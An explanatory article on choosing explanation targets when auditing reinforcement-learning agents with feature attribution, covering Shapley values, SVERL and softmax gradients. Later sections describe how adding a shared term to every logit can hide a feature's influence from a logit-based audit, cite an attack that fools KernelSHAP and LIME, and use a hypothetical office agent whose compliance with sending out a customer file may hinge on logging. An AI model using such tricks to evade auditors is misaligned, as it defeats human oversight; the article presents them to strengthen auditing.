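# Choosing what output to explain when auditing an agent's decision

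## What does an attribution explain?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a machine-learning model has computed. Each method takes one input and one number that the model computed from it, and scores each part of the input for its contribution to that number. Most of these methods were developed for classifiers, where the choice of number is easy. To learn why a network labelled a photograph "cat", one explains its score for "cat". The choice is not obvious for an agent, which is a system that chooses one action after another in some environment. An agent computes several numbers when it chooses an action, so whoever runs the attribution has to pick which one to explain, called the explanation target.

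### One decision and the numbers behind it

A hypothetical delivery cart in a warehouse receives three inputs at a junction: whether a person is in the aisle ahead, its battery charge, and the minutes left before the parcel is due. It can drive on, wait or take a detour. A person is in the aisle, and the cart drives on.

An auditor of this decision has to find out what the cart responded to and then judge whether that is acceptable. If the deadline outweighed the person, the warehouse may want to change what it rewards. If the cart hardly responded to the person, a camera may be at fault. Attribution can help with the first step, but the standard for judging has to come from somewhere else, such as the warehouse's safety rules. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against reading the scores as causal effects on the world.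 A large score for the person describes how the cart's number depends on that input, but it is not evidence of how people in aisles affect delivery times.

The three inputs together make up the cart's state, and each of them is a feature. The policy is the function that gives each available action a probability in a given state. A neural-network policy first computes a raw score for each action, the logit z, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

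π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Suppose the logits are 2 for driving on, 1 for waiting and 0 for the detour, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To find out why the cart drove on instead of waiting, an auditor can use waiting as the foil, the alternative for comparison, and look at the margin between the two logits. This margin is 1, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

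Other numbers describe what follows from the choice. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the agent receives a reward after each step. For example, the cart might get −1 for every step without a delivery and +10 for the delivery. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If γ is 0.9 and the cart delivers on the fourth step, the return from the first step is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58.

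Another run from the same junction may go differently, so averages are useful too. The state value, V, is the expected return from a state under a given policy. The action value, Q, is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. If Q is 6 for driving on, 5 for waiting and 2 for the detour, V is the average of these weighted by the policy's probabilities, about 5.4. The advantage, A = Q − V, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. The advantage is 0.6 for driving on and −0.4 for waiting.

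Whether the agent computes any of these values depends on its design. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes two common designs. A Q-learning agent learns an approximation of Q and chooses the action with the highest value, while the algorithm A3C learns both a policy and a value function. In designs like A3C, the policy is called the actor and the value estimate is called the critic. Training compares an action's outcome with the critic's estimate to determine whether the action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the actor can run without the critic. The critic also only approximates V, so for the cart it might output 5.1 when the true V is 5.4.

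Some goals, such as driving considerately, are hard to write as a reward formula. Engineers can instead show people pairs of recorded runs, ask which run in each pair they prefer, and train a reward model on the answers. The reward model scores runs (or, for a chatbot, responses), and engineers use those scores to train the policy.

Attributions of these numbers can give the same feature opposite signs, even though the numbers all belong to the same decision. Suppose that replacing the person with an empty aisle, while keeping the battery and the deadline the same, changes the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.5, −1 and −1. The logit for driving on was 0.5 higher with the person there, so an attribution of that logit gives the person a credit of +0.5. But the probability of driving on was lower with the person there, 0.67 against 0.86, so an attribution of the probability gives a credit of −0.19.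 The signs differ because the person raised the logits for waiting and detouring by more than the logit for driving on, and the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An auditor who saw only the logit attribution might report that the cart drives towards people.

### Three families of attribution

The calculation for the cart was a perturbation: change one part of the input and record how far the target moves. Write D for the full set of features and u(S) for the value of the target when only the features in S are available. The credit of feature i is

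a_i = u(D) − u(D ∖ {i})

Removing one feature at a time takes only one extra evaluation per feature. It goes wrong when features can substitute for each other. If the cart has both a camera and a laser scanner, and either is enough to make it stop, removing just one changes nothing, so both get zero credit.

Integrated Gradients starts from the gradient, the rate at which the target changes as one nudges an input. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the whole rise. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

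IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The credits sum to f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method needs access to the model's gradients and between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The features are players who join a game one at a time, and each earns the change in the target at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of those changes over all possible orders:

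φ_i = average over all orders O of [ u(P_i(O) ∪ {i}) − u(P_i(O)) ]

Here P_i(O) is the set of features that come before i in the order O. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the idea with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. A vote needs a simple majority. Whichever party joins second turns a failing vote into a passing one, and each party joins second in two of the six orders. So each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as the others. Averaging over orders would also split the credit between the camera and the scanner.

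Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, works from a sample of the subsets. Sarpong and Commey point out that it needs only black-box access, meaning the auditor just has to be able to submit inputs and read off the target.

Shapley values sum to a fixed total, the target's value with all features present minus its value with none. This property is called completeness, and one-at-a-time perturbation doesn't guarantee it. For f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), setting either input to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each input gets a credit of 1 and the credits sum to twice the change being explained. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of the credits their meaning. It also puts the credits in the target's units.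 Depending on the target, a credit of 0.3 is 0.3 logits, 30 percentage points of probability, or 0.3 points of expected reward, so comparing credits across these targets makes no sense.

The unit of an attribution is easy to overlook when the result is a picture. For agents that work from images, the usual display is a saliency map, which highlights the most influential pixels. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers have used these maps on reinforcement learning agents mainly as an exploratory tool. The training method in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its maps from the gradient of Q with respect to the observation. Without a caption, a viewer could easily think such a map shows what drives the policy.

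### Target, removal and summary

Two attributions of the same decision by the same agent can differ because of how they were computed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes each of 26 existing methods as a combination of three choices: how to remove a feature from the model, which model behaviour to analyse (the explanation target), and how to summarise the effects of the removals. The choices can be combined freely, and virtually any function can be the target, including a prediction, a loss or a hidden layer of the network. Integrated Gradients is not among the 26 because it never removes a feature outright, but its baseline serves much the same purpose as removal.

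Each choice alone can change the credits. Sarpong and Commey's example of x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) shows this for removal. Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit with the baseline (0, 0), but gives all of it to x₂ with the baseline (1, 0), because only x₂ differs from that baseline. For the summary, Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole output, while Shapley values split it evenly. The researchers find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

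Changing only the target can change which prompt tokens an attribution ranks as most important. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran Integrated Gradients on a language model's answers to 120 questions and explained the same generated tokens by logit, by log-probability and by probability. The rank correlations between the resulting rankings of prompt tokens were 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The study tested one method on one model with short answers, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the effect is large enough to take seriously.

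A policy network cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature means replacing its value. The simplest replacement is a fixed value. Marginal removal averages the target over values of the missing feature drawn independently of the other features, which can create impossible states, such as a person in the aisle and a silent motion sensor. Conditional removal draws only values that fit the remaining features. This keeps the states realistic, but it can credit a feature that the policy ignores. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a function that uses only X₁, where X₂ is correlated with X₁. Conditional removal gives X₂ some of the credit, while marginal removal gives it none. Similarly, if a warning lamp in the warehouse lights up whenever someone enters the aisle, conditional removal may credit the lamp even if the cart's policy does not use it.

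Covert and colleagues think conditional removal suits a search for hidden influences, such as a sensitive attribute that a model picks up through other features, while marginal removal comes closer to how the model calculates. The choice also matters to auditors because some attribution methods can be fooled. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on real data but appear not to under KernelSHAP and LIME, a similar method. The attack works because both methods query the model on unrealistic inputs, where it can behave differently.

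Covert and colleagues compared 30 combinations of removal and summary methods on a model that predicts income from census data, using data from 256 people. Replacing removed features with default values or uniformly random ones produced explanations far from all the rest, while the other removal methods roughly agreed. Among the summaries, Shapley values were close to most of the alternatives. These experiments can't show how much the target matters, because each of the three targets was tested on a different dataset. The targets were probabilities for the census data, the loss on single predictions for handwritten digits, and the loss over a whole dataset for breast cancer.

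A claim that two attribution methods disagree about an agent needs checking before anyone acts on it. Sarpong and Commey recommend that the auditor first confirm that both methods explain the same scalar output, and the first item on their reporting checklist is to name the model and that output.

### The candidate targets

Beechey and colleagues found that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often left it unclear what they explained. The researchers distinguish between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes, which may come from the agent or an outside observer. For the cart, the probability of driving on is behaviour, the expected return is an outcome, and the critic's 5.1 is a prediction.

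The table lists the candidate targets for an agent with an actor and a critic, and notes where a Q-learning agent differs. The last column lists what an auditor needs to evaluate each target on altered inputs. Integrated Gradients also needs gradients, so it can't be used to explain the return in most real environments.

| Target | What it measures | Does the deployed agent compute it? | Access required |
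|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of an action | The policy's raw score for the action | Yes | The policy network's outputs before softmax |
| Probability of an action | How likely the policy is to choose the action in this state | Yes | Output probabilities, or many repeated samples from the same state |
| Margin over a foil | How strongly the policy favours the action over a named alternative | Only implicitly, as the difference of two logits | Both logits or both probabilities |
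| Action value, Q | Expected return after taking the action | Usually not; a Q-learning agent computes an estimate and acts on it | A Q-network, or many simulated runs that begin with the action |
| State value, V | Expected return from the state under the policy | Usually not; the critic's estimate serves training | The saved critic, or many simulated runs |
| Advantage, A | How much better the action is than the policy's average | Usually not; training computes estimates | Estimates of both Q and V |
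| Return | Discounted reward in one actual run | No; it depends on what the environment does next | Logs for the run itself; a simulator or live reruns for altered inputs |
| Reward model's score | How well a run or response fits the preferences behind the model's training | Usually not; the score serves training | The reward model, or permission to query it |

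## How do explanations of actions, results and value estimates differ?

Computing a Shapley value requires a number u(S) for every subset S of the features. The function u is called the characteristic function, and choosing an explanation target means choosing this function. Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), defines one for each of three targets: behaviour, outcomes and predictions. The averaging over orders is the same for every target. The targets differ in whether one hides the features from the policy or from the value estimate, and in whether one then measures the return.

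### Hiding features from the policy or from the estimate

In a behaviour explanation, u(S) is the probability of the chosen action when the agent sees only the features in S. The framework uses conditional removal, so it averages over all states s′ that match the current state s on the visible features:

u(S) = E[ π(a | s′) | s′ matches s on S ]

This average gives more weight to states that the policy visits often. Beechey and colleagues prove that, among all policies that see only S, the averaged policy is closest to the original in mean squared error. They also considered retraining the agent on the reduced input, but a retrained agent solves a different problem and may act quite unlike the original. Another option they considered was to feed the agent a placeholder that stands for "unknown", but an agent that never met the placeholder in training has not learned to treat it that way.

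The outcome explanation builds on the behaviour explanation. The agent acts with the averaged probabilities in the state under audit, but in every other state it sees all the features and follows its usual policy. The expected return is then u(S), so a feature can receive credit only by changing what the agent does in the audited state.

For predictions, the agent's behaviour stays as it was and the features disappear from the value estimate V̂:

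u(S) = E[ V̂(s′) | s′ matches s on S ]

### A vehicle at two junctions

Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a driverless vehicle that passes two junctions. The road sign at the first junction has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrows. It loses 1 point for every turn and gains 10 for reaching the destination, without discounting.

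At the second junction, a left turn leads to the destination, so its return is −1 + 10 = 9. A right turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1. At the first junction, a right turn gives a reward of −1 and leads to the second junction, so its return is −1 + 9 = 8. A left turn at the first junction leads onto another two-turn route, which also has a return of −1 − 1 + 10 = 8.

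The vehicle passes each junction once per trip, so each junction has a weight of one half in the averages. The characteristic functions at the first junction are as follows.

| Target | Neither feature | Direction only | Distance only | Both | Credit for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |

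In the first row, hiding both features means that the vehicle could be at either junction. It turns right at one and left at the other, which averages to 0.5. An arrow pointing right occurs only at the first junction, and so does a distance of 10 miles, so either feature alone brings the probability up to 1. Direction therefore adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second:

φ_direction = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

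The same sum gives 0.25 for distance.

In the second row, a vehicle that sees neither feature turns right half the time and left the other half. Since both routes return 8, the expected return is 0.5 · 8 + 0.5 · 8 = 8. Seeing the sign doesn't change the expected return, so there is no difference to divide between the features.

The third row starts from 8.5 because an observer who knows nothing about the sign averages the values of the two junctions, 8 and 9. Either feature alone places the vehicle at the first junction and lowers the estimate to 8, so each feature gets ½ [(8 − 8.5) + (8 − 8)] = −0.25. The size matches the 0.25 in the first row only by coincidence, since the units differ.

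An auditor who sees only one of these rows can easily draw a false conclusion. From the behaviour credits, the auditor might decide that the vehicle needs the sign at the first junction to arrive on time, and recommend a backup sign. The sign determined the turn, but an auditor who sees only the outcome credits might conclude that the vehicle ignores it. The prediction credits reflect only that the first junction is farther from the destination than the second, but an auditor might take them as evidence that the sign harms the vehicle.

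At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the trip. With both features hidden, the expected return is 0.5 · 9 + 0.5 · (−1) = 4. Revealing either feature raises it to 9, so each gets an outcome credit of 2.5. The behaviour credits for the left turn are +0.25 each, the same as for the right turn at the first junction. An auditor who explains only the action therefore cannot distinguish a junction where the sign doesn't affect the trip from one where losing it could end the trip.

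### The effect of assumptions about missing features

In this example, distance received half the credit for the turn, even though the vehicle follows only the arrows. As with the warning lamp in the warehouse, conditional removal credits distance because it carries the same information as direction.

To show why this matters, Beechey and colleagues describe two agents that behave identically when they see the whole sign. Agent A follows the arrow if it can see it, and otherwise turns at random. Agent B can work out the turn from either feature, and turns at random only if it sees neither. For Agent A at the first junction, the probability of turning right is 0.5 with distance alone and 1 with direction alone. Direction therefore gets ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5 and distance gets 0. For Agent B, each feature gets 0.25. Conditional averaging would give Agent B's values for both agents.

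The return shows the same shift at the second junction. Agent A's expected return is 9 if it sees the arrow and 4 if it doesn't, so direction gets a credit of 5 and distance gets 0. For Agent B, direction and distance each get 2.5.

Marginal removal would describe Agent A correctly. With the distance fixed at 10 miles, the arrow would point right in half the draws and left in the other half, so distance alone would leave the probability at 0.5. But some of these draws produce signs that don't exist on this map, such as a left arrow with 10 miles to go. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because they consider a policy's response to an impossible state uninterpretable. They add that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so a policy that ignores a feature is rare. Both points are fair, but an auditor may be worried about a misprinted sign and would then need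 to test one of these impossible states.

The assumption about missing features and the choice of target have separate effects. At the first junction, the return credits are zero for both Agent A and Agent B, because the two routes are equally long under any assumption. But the split of behaviour credit between direction and distance depends entirely on the assumption. To find out how changing the target affects the credits, an auditor has to hold the assumption fixed.

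### Why explaining a value function does not explain performance

In several earlier studies, on emergency control of power grids and on traffic signals, researchers tried to explain agents by running SHAP on their value functions. SHAP is a popular software package for approximating Shapley values. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the first paper on SVERL, argued that this does not explain how well the agent performs. A value function predicts the return of the agent's existing policy with all features available. If the agent could not observe a feature, it would often act differently, and its return would change. Hiding the feature from the value function doesn't change the agent's actions, so the resulting credits cannot measure how the feature affects performance.

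Their simplest demonstration is a grid two squares wide and three high, with the goals along the top row. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching a goal adds 10. The best move from every square is north, for a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. When neither coordinate is known, the predicted Q-value of moving north from a bottom square is 8.5, the average of the two returns. Learning the height y lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the column x is already known, so y gets a credit of −0.5 and x gets 0. But the height contributes nothing to the agent's performance, because the agent goes north whatever it sees and its return from that square is 8 either way.

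The opposite error can occur in Tic-Tac-Toe. The agent plays X against an opponent that never makes a mistake, so with optimal play it always draws. A draw is worth 0 and a loss −1. In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the agent must mark the bottom-centre square on this move or lose. The outcome explanation gives the largest credits to the opponent's two squares, since an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. The prediction explanation correctly gives zero to all nine squares, because the value is 0 in every position and no square helps to predict it. An auditor with only the prediction explanation could conclude that the agent had not taken into account the threat it had just blocked.

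In the outcome map, the large positive credits on the opponent's squares mean that the agent benefits from seeing that the opponent has those squares, not from the opponent having them.

The first example has a constant policy and the second a constant value. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these unusual cases for clarity. But they also compared the outcome credits with the value-function credits in every state of a randomly built grid with 80 states, and the two differed persistently there too.

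In 2023 they still went too far in writing that applying Shapley values to a value function produces explanations with "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent". The 2025 paper contains a counterexample. In a dice game, the agent may re-roll either of two dice and wins if they add up to at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls the rest. If the dice show 3 and 6, the credits for the predicted return are −0.22 for the 3 and +0.23 for the 6. Across all states of the game, a die gets a negative credit exactly when the policy re-rolls it, so one could work out the policy from the prediction credits. The Q-learning agent's behaviour is also related to its value estimates, because it acts on them, and a feature changes the action if it raises one action's estimate above another's. A narrower claim is convincing: prediction credits may correspond to behaviour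 or performance, but the way they are calculated does not guarantee it.

The 2025 paper accordingly classifies the earlier studies' use of SHAP on a value function as a prediction explanation with marginal removal. It is a mistake to read such an explanation as an account of what the agent does or how much reward it receives. These small examples use exact values, so they don't address the further problem that a trained critic can misestimate the value of its own policy.

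Some studies ran SHAP on the single action that a policy outputs, coded as a number. This is a problem because hiding a feature then means averaging action codes, and the average of actions 1 and 2 is 1.5, which doesn't correspond to any action. SVERL avoids this by explaining the probability of each action.

### Mastermind and Minesweeper

The disagreements between targets can change from one step to the next. Beechey and colleagues use a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the agent has three guesses to find a hidden code of two letters, each A or B. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess. After each guess, a position clue gives the number of correct letters in the right place, and a second clue gives the number in the wrong place. The code in their example is AB.

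| Step | Agent's guess | Behaviour credits | Outcome credits | Prediction credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty board | AA | Large and positive for the empty bottom row | Zero for every feature | Large and negative for the empty bottom row |
| After the first clue | BA | Large and positive for the position clue | Large and positive for the position clue | Large and negative for the position clue |
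| After the second clue | AB | High for the previous guess and its clues | High for the same features | High for the same features |

On the empty board, the empty bottom row shows that the game is just starting. This information determines the guess and lowers the predicted return, since all the penalties are still to come. The return credits are zero because every first guess is equally good. An auditor who saw only the behaviour map could conclude that the empty row is important for winning, while one who saw only the outcome map could conclude that the first guess has nothing to do with the board.

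At the second step, the clue gets a negative sign when the target is the predicted return and a positive sign when the target is the outcome. The position clue after AA is 1, which leaves AB and BA as possible codes. The agent has to pick one and is wrong half the time, so its expected return from here is −0.5. A clue of 0 would have left only BB and an expected return of 0, so the clue of 1 lowers the prediction. The agent also needs the clue to avoid a wasted guess, which is why its outcome credit is large and positive. An auditor who mistook the prediction map for an account of performance might recommend hiding the clue from the agent, which would make it play worse.

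The Minesweeper experiment is larger, with a grid of 16 squares, two mines and about 175,000 states. The researchers trained the policy with Q-learning and estimated the returns by simulating games. In the two successive states they examined from one game, the square at (4, 2) gets the highest credit for behaviour and for the outcome. The agent opens that square first, and the number beneath it is the only clue that shows where the second mine is. The prediction map instead gives positive credit to opened squares and negative credit to unopened ones, because a more open board usually leaves less doubt about the mines. That map alone would suggest to an auditor that the agent responds to how much of the board is open, and would not direct them to the one clue that the next move depends on.

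A behaviour map can also mislead about which features are important for playing well, because it covers one action at a time. In one state of another grid from the 2023 paper, the x coordinate contributes more than the y coordinate to the probability of the best move, but the two contribute equally to the return because x also raises the probability of the worst move. Beechey and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at the best move would wrongly rank x above y. This suggests that a safety audit should explain the probability of the dangerous action as well as that of the action taken.

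### What the credits leave open

The outcome explanation measures how much observing a feature helps the agent, which is narrower than the feature's importance in the environment. *BXRL* (2026) points out that it can give zero to a feature that strongly affects the environment's dynamics if the agent can choose well without observing it. For example, an icy road may lengthen every journey but still be given zero if the vehicle would take the same route without knowing about the ice. *BXRL* proposes replacing the expected return with a measure of whatever behaviour the user wants to explain, then calculating how much observing each feature contributes to that measure. This extends the method to behaviour that the reward doesn't capture, but requires the user to define the measure.

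A negative outcome credit also needs careful interpretation. In a grid with five states, Beechey and colleagues find that the expected return from one state is 6.83 with neither coordinate visible, 7 with x alone or with both, and 6.5 with y alone. The Shapley values are about +0.33 for x and −0.17 for y. The y coordinate does no harm when the agent can also see x. When the agent sees only y, it is more likely to act as if it were in a neighbouring state where a different move is best. Removing y from the agent's inputs because of its negative credit would be a mistake if x might fail.

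The calculation also hides features only in the state under audit. An auditor worried about a camera that fails for a whole journey would do better with the global version from 2023, which hides the feature in every state and measures the return of the resulting policy.

Some auditors will want to summarise a feature's influence on the agent as a whole, but averaging its behaviour or prediction credits across states won't show this. Beechey and colleagues prove that for any policy, a feature's behaviour credits average to exactly zero over the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The same holds for prediction credits. Both kinds measure deviations from an average over those same states, so the deviations cancel out. A feature that decides every action would have the same average as one that decides none. Outcome credits don't have to cancel, but the researchers leave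 open whether their average is informative.

None of the three explanations identifies a causal mechanism. An auditor who sees a credit will usually come up with a story to explain it, and Beechey and colleagues (2023) insist that this story be tested separately. In the second Minesweeper state they examined, the two unopened squares with mines get negative outcome credits. A plausible story is that seeing these squares unopened makes the agent more likely to open them, which would end the game. The researchers checked this by explaining the probability of opening each square, and the credits were positive, which fits the story. But in the first state, seeing one of the mined squares unopened also made the agent more likely to open it, and the outcome credit was not negative. There, the same observation raised the probability of the best move by much more.

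An error in a taxi simulation shows why a plausible explanation is not enough. In the 2023 paper, three specialists working with exact values in this toy problem reported that the taxi's x coordinate contributed little to its performance compared with its y coordinate, and gave a sensible reason involving heavily penalised mistakes at pick-up. Their 2025 paper corrects the result, because the values for the two coordinates had been swapped, and traces the faulty explanation to looking at only some of the feature combinations that enter a Shapley value.

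### Approximating the credits

Exact calculation is possible only for small problems, because every subset of the features requires a separate average over the state space. The Minesweeper game is already close to the limit. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, November 2025) introduced FastSVERL, a set of approximations in which neural networks learn the quantities that take too much computation to calculate exactly.

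The first network learns the behaviour characteristic by predicting the policy's action probabilities from a state in which a special value replaces the hidden features. Many states look alike once some features are hidden, so the network minimises its squared error by predicting the policy's average action probabilities across those states. The framework defines the behaviour characteristic as this average. A network for predictions works the same way, with the value estimate as its target. For outcomes, another network learns the expected return for every combination of a state under audit and a set of visible features, using the behaviour network's output as the action probabilities in that state. A final network learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once, and a correction makes them add up to the right total.

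Beechey and Şimşek checked the outcome explanations against exact values in a Mastermind game with 53 states and 8 features. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour characteristic, the outcome characteristic and the final Shapley values. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, which is small for this game's returns, which range from −2 to 1, but would matter for a behaviour credit like the 0.25 in the road-sign example. The errors are also averages over all states and features, so the credits for a particular decision could be further off.

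Errors build up along the chain. Networks trained on an earlier network's approximate output were less accurate than networks trained on exact values. This is a particular problem for outcome explanations, which need the longest chain. For behaviour and predictions, a shortcut skips the first network and uses one randomly drawn matching state at each training step. In the tiny Mastermind game, it halved the total training time for behaviour explanations and matched the accuracy of training on exact values. For outcomes it saved little computation, because most of the computation goes into learning the returns.

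In a Mastermind game with 15 features and over 100,000 states, it was still feasible to compute exact explanations of behaviour and predictions, but not of outcomes. The approximate behaviour and prediction explanations were close to the exact ones. The largest game has 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training there stabilised after roughly as many updates as in somewhat smaller games, which is encouraging for the amount of compute needed. But Beechey and Şimşek caution that a low training loss doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, because the final network can reproduce the earlier network's approximations perfectly and still be wrong about the agent. They also have no convergence proof for the outcome characteristic. Its loss doesn't settle at a fixed value, so in the large games they trained it for a fixed number of updates.

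An auditor will often have only logs from earlier versions of an agent. In the tiny game, explanations trained on such data were less accurate than those trained on fresh runs of the final policy, even after the old data was reweighted to resemble the new policy. Explanations can also go out of date while the agent is still learning. Errors spiked as the agent improved when the explanation networks were updated only once or twice per agent update, but stayed relatively low with ten or fifty updates. FastSVERL has so far run only on grids and Mastermind, and no user study has tested whether its explanations help people judge an agent.

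## Should an auditor explain a logit, a probability or a margin?

SVERL explains behaviour by dividing up the probability of an action. An auditor with access to the policy network could instead explain the action's logit, or its margin over a foil. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that much of the work on saliency maps explains single logits. Doing so is risky in an audit, because part of a logit can have no effect on what the agent does.

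### The part of a logit that cancels out

Suppose a developer adds the same amount g(s) to every logit of a policy. The amount may depend on the state s in any way, as long as it is the same for all actions. The new probability of action a is

exp(z_a + g(s)) / Σ_b exp(z_b + g(s)) = exp(g(s)) · exp(z_a) / [exp(g(s)) · Σ_b exp(z_b)] = π(a | s)

The factor exp(g(s)) cancels, so the policy is unchanged in every state. This property is called the shift invariance of softmax. But the attribution of a single logit does change. Removal, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are all additive, which means that a feature's credit for a sum of two functions is the sum of its credits for each. Each feature's credit for z_a therefore changes by its credit for g. By choosing g, the developer can give the features any credits without affecting the agent's behaviour.

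Srinivas and Fleuret made this argument for classifiers and concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Yet saliency maps of logits usually highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that this is because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what the images in each class look like. The gradient of the "cat" logit would then show which changes make an image more typical of cats, rather than what makes the network choose "cat" over "dog". They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by making the networks' implicit image models fit the data better or worse. The saliency maps improved or deteriorated accordingly. If policies behave similarly, a sensible-looking heatmap of the "brake" logit may only show what braking situations usually look like.

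### Moving a heatmap without changing the outputs

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the algebra on VGG19, a standard image classifier. They explained its outputs with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer and displays the result as a heatmap. They summed the activations in the top-left corner of that layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. The probabilities stayed the same and their heatmaps did not move, but the logit heatmaps moved to the upper-left corner, whether the picture showed a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

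Further training would not remove the added amount from the altered network, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and its gradient with respect to that amount is zero. Lerma and Lucas think the problem could also arise by accident for this reason.

The paper describes someone tampering with a public model to undermine confidence in it. A developer facing an audit might instead want to hide a fault. If an agent responds to a feature it shouldn't, its developer could add the same function g of the input to every logit, choosing g to cancel that feature's credit in the logit of the dangerous action. Every behavioural test would give the same results as before, and the explanation of that logit would not show the feature's influence. The demonstration covers one network and a few pictures, but the algebra holds for any policy that ends in a softmax.

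An auditor can block this trick by explaining log-probabilities, probabilities or margins, since g cancels from all of them, but other weaknesses remain. The attack on KernelSHAP described earlier exploits unrealistic inputs and doesn't depend on logits. Srinivas and Fleuret show that two networks can have nearly the same loss but very different loss gradients.

### An urgent message and a logging notice

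A hypothetical office agent receives a request to send a customer file to an outside address. Let m be 1 if an urgent message accompanies the request, and let c be 1 if the agent's instructions include a notice that all actions are logged. The agent can comply or refuse, and its logits are

z_comply = 2m + 3c

z_refuse = 3c

With both features present, the logits are 5 and 3, and the probability of complying is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. An attribution of z_comply, measured from a baseline of zero, gives 3 to the notice and 2 to the message. An auditor might report that the agent complied mainly because of the notice and expect it to act differently when nobody keeps a log.

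But removing the notice lowers the logits to 2 and 0, which leaves the probability at 0.88. Removing the message instead leaves both logits at 3 and lowers the probability to 0.5. The margin is (2m + 3c) − 3c = 2m, so an attribution of the margin gives 2 to the message and nothing to the notice, which matches their effects on the behaviour.

An intervention test that measures the logit would miss the error. If the auditor removes the notice, the logit for complying drops by 3, exactly as the attribution predicted. Srinivas and Fleuret warn of this problem in a popular test that deletes pixels to check a saliency map, and they recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

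With the same agent, a developer could hide the message by setting g = −2m. The logits then become 3c for complying and 3c − 2m for refusing. The agent behaves as before, but the logit for complying no longer depends on the message.

### How the gradients differ

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how gradients pass through softmax. Write π_a for π(a | s). If z_b rises slightly, π_a changes at the rate π_a(1 − π_a) when b is the same action as a, and at the rate −π_a·π_b when it is a different one. With the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the input are

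∇ log π_a = ∇z_a − Σ_b π_b ∇z_b

∇π_a = π_a (∇z_a − Σ_b π_b ∇z_b)

The sum is the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Subtracting it removes whatever the logits have in common. For the office agent, the gradients at m = c = 1 are as follows.

| Target | Gradient for the message | Gradient for the notice | Does adding g to every logit change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
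| Logit of complying | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Log-probability of complying | 0.24 | 0 | No |
| Probability of complying | 0.21 | 0 | No |
| Margin over refusing | 2 | 0 | No |

At a single input, the gradient of the probability π_a is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by π_a. This factor is the same for every feature, so the two gradients rank the features identically. But π_a changes along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. Explaining the probability gives relatively more weight to the parts of the path where the action is likely, so the two rankings can differ. An example in Lerma and Lucas fits this account. The maps for probability and log-probability were almost indistinguishable with Grad-CAM, which takes the gradient at one point, but differed with a variant that integrates along a path.

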